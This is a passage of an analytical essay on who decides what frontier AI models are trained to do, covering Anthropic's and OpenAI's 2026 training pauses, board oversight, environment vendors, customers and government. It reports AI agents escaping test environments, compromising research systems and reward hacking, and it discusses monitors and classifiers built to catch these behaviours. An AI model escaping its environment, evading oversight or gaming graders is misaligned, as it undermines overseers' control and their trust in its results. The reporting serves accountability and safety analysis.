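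Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, but it has not said why the reviewers made these mistakes. They may have been overworked, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that reviewers stopped trusting them. More staff could help with overwork but would do little to restore that trust.

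After the July disclosures, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that the company had previously argued it would not immediately need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

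The experiment with 80 faulty environments, described earlier, helps to explain why Anthropic went to this trouble. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found that the resulting model seemed well behaved in tests with no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of what it would do when a score was at stake. If a developer can't rely on testing the finished model, it has to catch bad environments before or during training.

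In a follow-up in September, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment environments, which train a model to behave as intended, made the model less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. The people who control the mix of environments therefore influence how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

In its August account, Anthropic writes that "we" rolled back the run and froze the environments. That is normal for a company blog post, but a board or regulator couldn't tell from it whom to question. Anthropic identifies groups that build and check environments, but not who had the authority to stop everyone's work for a month.

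### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training that same summer. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service that training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, that run restarted on August 28.

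Anthropic paused its riskier environments, while OpenAI paused its newest models. Anthropic had also frozen its environments in April, before it knew about the break-ins, whereas OpenAI paused its models in response to an incident.

OpenAI was more specific about who can stop training in an emergency. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own description people have to carry it out. The rule covers dangerous behaviour during training, so it would not help an employee who thought the company was training the wrong skills.

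A pause also frees computing power for other work. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model that it suspected of having critical hacking ability. OpenAI reports that over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. Based on these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

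So a pause can change the order in which skills develop without slowing training much overall. The order in which work restarts matters for the same reason. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which gave that work a head start over everything still waiting. This was probably sensible, but it was also a decision about priorities that the company made during an emergency.

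Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that ad hoc decisions were not enough. He wants slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify.

### What OpenAI's board and safety committee can review

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

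The committee has used these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee acted. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff.

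The committee's remit covers a skill only when the skill looks dangerous. The committee could object to training that made a model better at hacking. Nothing in the memorandum requires it to consider whether the company should teach medicine before accounting, or whether the company has neglected a useful skill. It can stop some things, but it doesn't start training on a skill or decide how much weight that training gets.

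The boundary matters because another clause in the memorandum requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The directors may therefore consider profit when judging whether to adopt OpenAI's most prominent goal, an automated researcher, only if that decision is ordinary research strategy rather than a safety issue. OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security", so nobody outside the company can tell which rule applies.

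OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, lists AI research as one of them. Under the framework, the company would stop development once a model reached a critical level of that ability. OpenAI is deliberately training models towards a skill that its own policy classes as dangerous. The goal and the policy are compatible if the safeguards are ready in time. But the framework takes effect as a model approaches a threshold, which may be years after executives chose the goal.

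The Foundation's full board has a wider remit than its committee. Its duty is to the mission, so a director could fairly ask whether the current mix of skills serves humanity well. However, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors who approved a goal for the company would therefore have to review their own decision on behalf of the Foundation.

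### What Anthropic's trust can review

At Anthropic, a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, now chooses four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026. Those votes let them elect the other three directors.

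The trust has limited power over one of its four directors. The board's nominating committee can reject that director's appointment, or removal without cause, and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The trustees can also stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But as of early October the trust agreement was not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

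On paper, the trust comes closer than OpenAI's safety committee to reviewing skills. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and leadership on how to maximise the benefits of advanced AI as well as reduce its risks, which could easily include advice on which skills should come first. But they can only advise, and they would need to know what the company was training. According to a 2023 description on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they receive advance notice of certain important board actions. A post-training team can change the training mix without board action, so the trustees probably wouldn't learn of it through these notices.

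Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in February 2026, which Williams and Freund analyse in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research. The board and the trust must approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. None of this requires anyone to justify the order in which Anthropic develops harmless skills.

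The list of risks can also leave out a skill that soon becomes important. The February version no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a subject under assessment. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview less than two months later, it relied on its testing and its executives' judgement rather than on a category in this policy.

### Whether a company can hold itself to account

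There is a good case for leaving these decisions to the companies. Their staff can read the training records and act within hours. An outside inspector probably wouldn't have noticed Mythos Preview's odd notes to a reviewer, let alone soon enough to limit the loss to three days of training. Companies have also accepted burdens. OpenAI says its new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research, and its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Competition also gives developers a reason to teach useful skills, since customers can switch to a model that does their work better.

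The argument that competition holds AI companies accountable applies best to paying customers. Unlike a bank that buys access to a model, a clerk whose job the model learns to do can't put pressure on the developer by taking business elsewhere. Customers also see a skill only after the developer has trained it, and they can't easily tell what the model might have learned instead.

The companies' own records are another reason for doubt. Anthropic's reviewers approved faulty environments. At OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test in late June but advised that it did not have to be stopped. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. The February version of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund think Anthropic was right to be honest about a promise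 it might not keep, and that its new risk reports partly make up for the change. But they conclude that the company will in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

An internal body also needs enough power to withstand opposition to its decisions. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. But the board couldn't make the dismissal last. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker recalls the episode when asking who could really say no at Anthropic.

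Staff who raise concerns are in a weaker position than directors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information and say they worked with outside organisations within the norms of the time. This is only their side of the dispute. Their broader point holds even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. Employees who don't know what they may say to outsiders will probably say less, and an oversight committee without its own staff depends on what employees tell it.

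Christiano (2026), a member of OpenAI's safety committee, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors, but according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are again matters of risk.

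Companies need internal controls to find broken environments, and outside checks can make those controls more reliable. But neither company has published evidence that any internal body regularly reviews the choice of skills. A board could start doing so immediately by asking to see the planned mix before each large training run, requiring a named person to defend it, and recording what the directors decided. That would make the head of post-training accountable to the board, in Bovens's sense, but the company would still not be accountable to the clerk, who would have no right to see the mix, question it or object.

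## Environment vendors and large customers

Some outsiders can influence which skills a developer trains. Vendors supply many of the training environments, and businesses such as banks and law firms supply much of the revenue. AI companies and banks are both customers, but an AI company that buys an environment decides how to use it, while a bank that buys access to a finished model gets whatever skills the developer chose to train.

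The four questions used earlier to find who decides give these answers:

| Party | Can it start the training? | Can it stop it? | Does it set the weight in the mix? | Would the result differ without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment vendor | No, it can only offer tasks | Only by refusing to sell | No | Yes, if nobody else would have built the tasks |
| AI company that buys environments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own model |
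| Business that buys access to a model | No | No | No | Sometimes, if its money changes the developer's plans |
| Business that pays for its own version of a model | Yes, for the extra training | Yes, for the extra training | Yes, for the extra training | Yes, for that version |

### What a vendor controls

A vendor helps determine which tasks exist and what counts as success in them. How much freedom it has depends on how it sells. In a talk recorded in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that customers most often order a certain kind of task and pay for each one. The customer picks the field, and Mercor's experts fill in the details. But Mercor has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, and it chooses their subjects before anyone places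 an order. Foody said newer AI developers mostly buy these ready-made datasets. A vendor's own choices therefore probably matter most to the developers least able to afford custom ones.

How a vendor defines success can matter as much as the subject an environment covers. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (Wright, 2026) describes a customer-support environment that rewards a model when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". The model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. A buyer can rewrite such a grader only if someone notices the fault.

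After delivery, the vendor has little control over how the developer uses an environment. The developer can use it for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce good examples for a model to imitate. Barber and Denain found that vendors often don't know which of these their customers are doing. One founder said a question about the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning "would be pretty hard to answer". An employee at another vendor guessed that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. Another founder said developers that trail the leaders prefer imitation, because adding examples is easier than running reinforcement learning at scale.

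The harm a fault does can depend on how the customer uses the environment. If the support environment's grader accepts unsolved tickets, reinforcement learning will strengthen the model's habit of leaving tickets unsolved each time the grader passes one. If staff pick out good attempts for the model to imitate, they might discard the failed ones. In a test, the fault would inflate the model's score without directly teaching it anything. A vendor that discovers the fault therefore has to ask its customer what harm it did.

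Questions about a vendor's sales may also have to cover old ones, because an environment can keep shaping models long after the vendor's contract ends. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, and they feed records of earlier attempts back into training.

### Few buyers and many sellers

Most vendors depend on a handful of customers, while the largest developers can choose among dozens of vendors. Suppose a vendor earns half its revenue from a developer that buys equally from 12 vendors. If they stop doing business, the vendor loses that half and the developer loses a twelfth of its supply. The developer can leave more easily, so it can push for a lower price or an earlier deadline, and it can refuse to explain how it uses the tasks.

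Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic encourages this competition. In January 2026, they reported that it worked with more than a dozen environment vendors and was often a new firm's first customer. They think it wanted many suppliers so that environments would become interchangeable and cheaper. OpenAI bought from fewer vendors but spent more on data overall, and was building an in-house team to rely less on vendors. At Google DeepMind, researchers on separate teams drove the purchases. A vendor there may need to persuade only one team, and separate purchasing makes it harder for anyone to see everything the company has bought.

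Even a very large vendor can lose customers quickly. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped using it after its deal with Meta because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they were requesting.

Mercor seems to be in a stronger position. Hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of its data in March 2026, and Foody told Lazarus that every frontier developer had expanded its business with Mercor since. Lazarus suggests this could show loyalty, or that developers have no other supplier for that much work. Customers left Scale because a competitor took charge of it, and Mercor's breach, though embarrassing, did not give a competitor control.

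Exclusive contracts also affect who gets a skill first. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks sell for four to five times as much as shared ones, the same premium that Invisible Technologies reports. Suppose a shared set of tasks sells for $100,000 and an exclusive set for $450,000. A vendor that could have sold the shared set to three buyers gives up $300,000 by selling it exclusively. The buyer presumably pays the remaining $150,000 to keep the tasks away from competitors.

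In an exclusive sale, the buyer gets a head start, and its rivals have to build or commission something similar. The vendor gets more money now but becomes more dependent on one customer. Neither an exclusive nor a shared sale gives the public any say.

### Mergers and investors from the AI companies

Mercor has been buying other vendors. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which made training data, tests and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that advised on the deal. In July it bought Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Foody writes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (2026) that Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and that Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders while Deeptune builds the software around them.

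Foody had also invested his own money in Deeptune's $43 million funding round in March. He told Lazarus that the prospect of buying the company was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". The other individual investors included OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, according to Fortune (2026).

The combined company can offer developers a complete environment, which should save them time, but they lose an independent supplier. Before the purchase, a developer unhappy with Mercor's tasks could have hired other experts and used Deeptune's software without paying Mercor. As Mercor grows, a small group of its managers and experts will decide what counts as success in a larger share of simulated office work.

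Mercor also publishes APEX, a family of benchmarks that rank models on professional tasks. Asked how he prices data, Foody said customers want to reach the top of a particular leaderboard, and Mercor works out what that is worth to them and how many tasks they would need. He didn't say that customers were trying to climb Mercor's own leaderboards, but a company that both ranks models and sells data to improve them can create demand for its own product.

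Staff at AI companies have invested in other vendors too. Dina reports that Bespoke Labs' backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, invested in Plato, according to Stanciuc.

These investors may simply be good at judging environments, and their advice could help a young company avoid building useless ones. But someone who owns shares in a vendor has a conflict of interest if they also help a developer choose suppliers. There is no public evidence that any of these investors influenced a purchase. Still, a developer's board would have good reason to ask who owns shares in its vendors and whether those people take part in buying decisions, especially if researchers do the buying.

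### Who is to blame for bad environments

In August 2026 a former employee of an environment vendor, who posts on X as SkyeSharkie, described how the firm made the environments it sold for training models to use computers and other software tools. According to the post, the firm hurriedly built nearly all of them with AI-written code, and they failed to reproduce the real programs reliably. Staff could mark an environment as faulty, but managers strongly discouraged this because it reduced the amount of training data. Instead, staff were supposed to find a part that worked and write tasks around it.

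The firm also encouraged staff and models to work around the faults to get the grader's approval, which the writer saw as encouraging reward hacking. Another problem was that the firm replaced the names of some real programs with invented ones but left others unchanged, so a model could not tell from the names what belonged to the exercise.

This is one person's account of one unnamed employer, written after a layoff. The writer believes the rush for volume is normal across the industry but offers only personal experience as evidence. Wright, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, supports part of the account from the buyer's side, having seen environments that crash under light use or carry information over from one attempt to the next. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old records after the model has changed them. The model acts sensibly on the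 wrong information, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Wright says researchers then have to throw the vendor's work away, sometimes after it has ruined a training run.

Wright mainly blames the vendors, while the former employee also blames the AI companies for asking for too much, too quickly. Both could be right. Foody said some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Spending an hour checking each task would take more than 300 people working full time. A developer that pays by the task and sets a tight deadline gives its vendor a reason to skip the checking, although the vendor knows when it has done so and the developer may not.

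The same person later claimed that Anthropic had responded by pausing some purchases of training data because of poor quality and expanding the team that checks outside work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claim under the writer's display name, Utah Teapot. The writer attributed it to people in the data industry but would not identify them. This is hearsay from the person who made the original complaint, so it doesn't independently corroborate that complaint. Anthropic's August account of its training pauses does not mention stopping purchases. It also doesn't include how many of the faulty environments Anthropic found came from vendors, so its figures can't show whether outside work is worse than Anthropic's own.

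If the claim is true, a buyer used its power to stop training on poor tasks, and vendors were held accountable for their work through lost sales. If Anthropic paused all purchases, vendors with sound environments would have lost sales too. A developer could treat vendors more fairly, and give them a better incentive, by telling each one what was wrong and paying for repairs that pass a second check.

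### How revenue steers training

Businesses that buy models influence training mostly through developers' forecasts of what will sell. The vendor's founder who said developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable meant commercially valuable, which can exclude skills that are worth a great deal to people who can't pay for them.

Suppose a developer can train a model to process invoices or to help tenants respond to eviction notices, and each would cost $5 million. Businesses would pay $40 million for the invoice skill. The legal help would save tenants $100 million, but they could pay only $3 million. The developer would make $35 million on invoices and lose $2 million on tenants, even though the tenants' benefit is larger. It would probably choose invoices, even if no customer asked it to neglect tenants.

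Tests can build the same preference into a developer's research. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations, which OpenAI picked from sectors that each make up more than 5% of the economy. Experts compare a model's work with that of a human professional. The test is a sensible way to measure commercial usefulness, but it leaves out unpaid care and work in smaller sectors. Kourabi and Patel note that it leans towards unusually specific digital tasks.

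Training models on skills that are hard to score can be delayed even when customers would pay for those skills. Foody often asks people how much of their job involves dealing with others, and most say 60% or 70%. He estimates that only about 1% of tests measure this ability in models. These figures are rough, and Foody plans to sell environments with simulated coworkers. But the gap is plausible, because a program can check a spreadsheet total far more easily than it can judge whether a manager calmed an angry colleague.

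*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economists usually model the direction of technology as a result of prices or policy and seldom examine leaderboards or benchmark design. Foody's account of pricing suggests that these could matter because a developer chooses a leaderboard, the vendor calculates how many tasks it would take to climb it, and the AI model learns whatever the leaderboard measures.

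A single customer rarely decides the outcome. Suppose nine banks each offer $1 million for a model that can process loans, and the training would cost $5 million. If one bank withdrew, the developer would go ahead anyway, so each bank could say that it made no difference. Under Thompson's adjusted test, each offer still counts as a cause, because it would have changed the decision if only four other banks had made offers.

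A business has much more control if it pays for its own version of a model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has a team that builds custom models with large customers, and that start-ups offer similar services for less. Mercor works with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Foody said in his talk that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing power. By his account, the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor supplied both the tasks and the test, though Foody said the model also improved on GDPval.

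At Foody's example price of $2,000 a task, those tasks would cost $3.6 million, bringing the total to about $4.1 million. A large company could afford that, but a legal aid charity probably couldn't. A company that pays for the extra training can start and stop it and decide what goes into it, so it should answer to its own clients for the results. The original developer remains responsible for what it taught the model beforehand.

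### Companies whose software the model learns to use

Some of a developer's customers can also help train its models. A company that makes laboratory or shopping software knows how its product works and where users get stuck. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think these companies often help create tasks or environments, but say they don't know the details.

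Such a partner could influence what counts as success. A company that earns money from online sales has a reason to reward a model for completing a purchase, even when finding a used item elsewhere or advising against buying anything might serve the shopper better. If the partner writes the tasks, the developer's staff would have to look for this bias themselves, because the model would get high scores whether or not the tasks were biased.

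Software companies can also resist. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI was negotiating for access, perhaps in return for using Amazon's cloud services and chips. A developer can still train a model on a copy of a shop, but Amazon's refusal makes the resulting skill less useful, which gives the developer a reason to train something else or make a deal. Google has another advantage because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail. It can train its models on the real products and see how people use them, and it has made Gmail harder for others to copy.

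### Mechanize's argument that the course is set

All of this assumes that the choices make a difference. The environment vendor Mechanize thinks they make very little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. Their argument goes like this:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and people usually make it soon after it becomes possible.
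2. Governments can delay a technology, but they can't keep the world from developing one that offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and a company can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others.

Barnett and colleagues support their claim about timing with inventions that people made independently at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

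These examples show that if one inventor had failed, another would often have succeeded soon afterwards. But we can't learn from a list of inventions how many others were possible for decades before anyone tried to make them. The argument is also about the long run. Even if AI will eventually do every job, it could learn medicine three years before accounting or three years after. Developers with similar technology have made different choices. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel found that OpenAI was working on discovering new drugs while Anthropic concentrated on getting drugs through development and approval.

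On government control, Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power, which countries could replace with coal or gas, with nuclear weapons, which had no substitute and spread despite international efforts. They also note that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They discount human cloning as an apparent counterexample because it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't prevent it. That concession matters because, for a 55-year-old bookkeeper, a ten-year delay could last until retirement.

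The case for replacing workers rests on scale. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) see more scope for choice. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they compare hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives step-by-step instructions so that an airline can use untrained people, which makes a mechanic's training less valuable. Another makes that training more valuable by helping qualified mechanics diagnose faults they couldn't have found alone. Both could make maintenance cheaper.

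Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool has to be almost flawless to replace an expert, while a less reliable one can still help. This argument gets weaker as AI improves, and Mechanize anticipated it by predicting that AI would assist workers in the short run and replace them later. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument about incentives holds up better. They think leading companies expect to earn more from automation, and that the AI field's devotion to building machines that exceed all human abilities also encourages it. If so, widespread investment in automation doesn't show that it was the only possible path.

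Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz also reject fatalism. In slides for a 2022 conference, they wrote that human decisions drive technological progress "for now, at least" (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2022). Their later working paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, uses an economic model to examine which innovations help workers (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026). In the model, that depends on whether an innovation makes labour more useful, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the product's cost goes to labour. Steering innovation is worth more where the safety net works badly. Its benefits grow at first as technology reduces the value of labour, but past a certain point they shrink, and governments do better to redistribute income. Korinek and Stiglitz could therefore accept much of Mechanize's forecast and still think today's choices matter.

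Some critics of steering don't share Mechanize's view. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans wants technology to reduce inequality but doubts that anybody knows what "pro-worker AI" means. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that millions of business decisions shape technology's effect on jobs. That describes well how businesses use AI, but only a few companies choose which skills frontier models are trained on. Gans's doubt is harder to answer, because a model that has learned accounting might help an accountant or replace one, and we can't tell which from the share of accounting in the training mix.

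We might learn more from the design of the tasks. An accounting environment could reward a model for closing the books alone, or for helping a simulated junior accountant find and understand the errors. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* proposes benchmarks that measure how well people and AI perform together, which would give developers a reason to build environments that reward helping. An employer could still use the model to cut jobs, but the developer would at least have trained it to help accountants do their work.

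Mechanize sells environments, and its essay ends by inviting engineers to help speed up automation. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it. Even if the argument is right, it excuses less than it seems to. It applies Thompson's "someone else would have" excuse to a whole industry, and Barnett and colleagues themselves say that companies can hasten the change. A forum could therefore ask a developer why it taught a model accounting this year, what precautions it took, and whether it gave anyone time to prepare. It would make less sense to blame the developer for machines being able to do accounting at all.

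If the economists are right, a forum can also ask why the developer trained a model to replace accountants rather than to work with them. The developer might answer that it followed its incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues take that possibility seriously, and most of their nine proposals are aimed at governments. They want governments to change a tax code they consider tilted, enforce competition law, and protect workers' expertise from companies that would take it without paying. Legislators who leave those incentives in place would also be accountable.

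## Governments as customers, funders and rule-makers

Governments can change the incentives that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. They can also deal with AI developers directly by buying models, funding research, writing rules and going to court. American authorities did all of these in 2026, but most of their actions affected how people could use a finished model or when a company could release it, and few affected training.

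### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the opinion of the court that later heard the case.

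On February 27 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018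 law on the security of government purchases. The August ruling had limited practical effect because it did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other systems.

The two sides were arguing about how Claude could be used. None of the disputed terms that became public required Anthropic to teach Claude a skill or stop teaching one. But use and training are hard to separate entirely, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A contract might allow an intelligence analyst to ask about a classified weapons report, but the model might still decline to discuss it. The analyst would then need a model that the developer had trained differently.

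In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said the models were less likely to refuse to work with classified material and better at the languages and dialects those agencies need. It also said it had built them using feedback from its government customers. So government buyers probably influenced training, in the same way as a company that pays for its own version of a model. Anthropic has not published how it trained these models, or whether that work changed the versions it sells to everyone else.

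The money alone gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic's main models. Even if the department had paid the full $200 million in a single quarter, that would have equaled about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The order to contractors was a much bigger threat because it could have driven away private customers who also work for the military. A government that can make such threats could also use them to demand changes in training. Anthropic could at least challenge the government in court, whereas no developer could do that to a bank that took its business elsewhere.

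### The Genesis Mission's list of challenges

Public funding can favour a skill more openly. Trump established the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, published a list of 26 problems for it in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026).

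The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists what the US government would like AI to help with first, including manufacturing, building construction, biotechnology, critical mineral supply, nuclear power and fusion. No frontier developer has published anything as specific about its own training.

The challenges are assignments for the government's national laboratories, which will try to solve them with AI, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* shortly before the list came out. The department also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including private companies, to build the programme's infrastructure, according to Cummings (2026) in *DOE Unveils 26 AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission, Signs 24 Partners*. The visible effect on developers so far is that some have joined this partnership, but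 agreeing to help build a platform doesn't commit a company to training its next model on critical minerals.

The programme could still affect training later, because the government owns equipment that can check scientific answers. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes a platform that links models and experiments in "closed loops". For example, a model might propose 100 alloys, a robotic laboratory would make and test them, and the results would go back to the model. This setup has most of the parts of a training environment, and if the laboratory also turned each test result into a score, a developer could use it for reinforcement learning.

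To be used for training, a challenge would need a clear measure of success, which some of the challenges may lack. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals. Its argument is about good policy, but the same precision would make a challenge easier to train on. For example, a grader could check whether a reactor layout passes specified safety simulations and uses 10% less steel, but couldn't score a goal as broad as "make nuclear energy cheaper."

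Grants could also correct some of the bias towards skills that businesses will pay for. In the earlier example, a developer would have lost $2 million on legal help for tenants and made $35 million on invoices. If the developer had the staff and computing power for both, a grant of slightly more than $2 million would make the tenants' skill worth adding. If it had enough for only one, the grant would have to exceed $37 million, to cover the loss and replace the profit from invoices. Even that might be good value for the public, since the skill would save tenants $100 million.

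### China's programmes for data and adoption

China's government has tried to influence the supply of training data and the demand for AI. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities as bases for data labelling, the work of preparing and annotating examples for AI training. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for more high-quality datasets and set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

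Adoption targets of this kind give developers reason to expect that factories, hospitals and government offices will be buying, which makes skills for those places more attractive. The targets don't specify how much of a training run to devote to each. If the Forbes report cited earlier is right, China's largest developers have bought from American data-labelling firms despite state support for data.

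China influences training more directly through its rules than through its spending. Measures in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use lawful sources of training data and to produce content that upholds "core socialist values". Developers have to account for both requirements when they train a model. The rules restrict what a model learns to say, but the company still decides whether to teach it accounting before medicine. They also show that a government with power over training may use it for purposes other than promoting useful skills.

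### What three American documents of June 2026 would do

In the first week of June 2026, the White House, two members of Congress and OpenAI each proposed how the federal government should handle frontier AI. The proposals differ a good deal on testing, but none would have the government decide which skills a company trains its models on.

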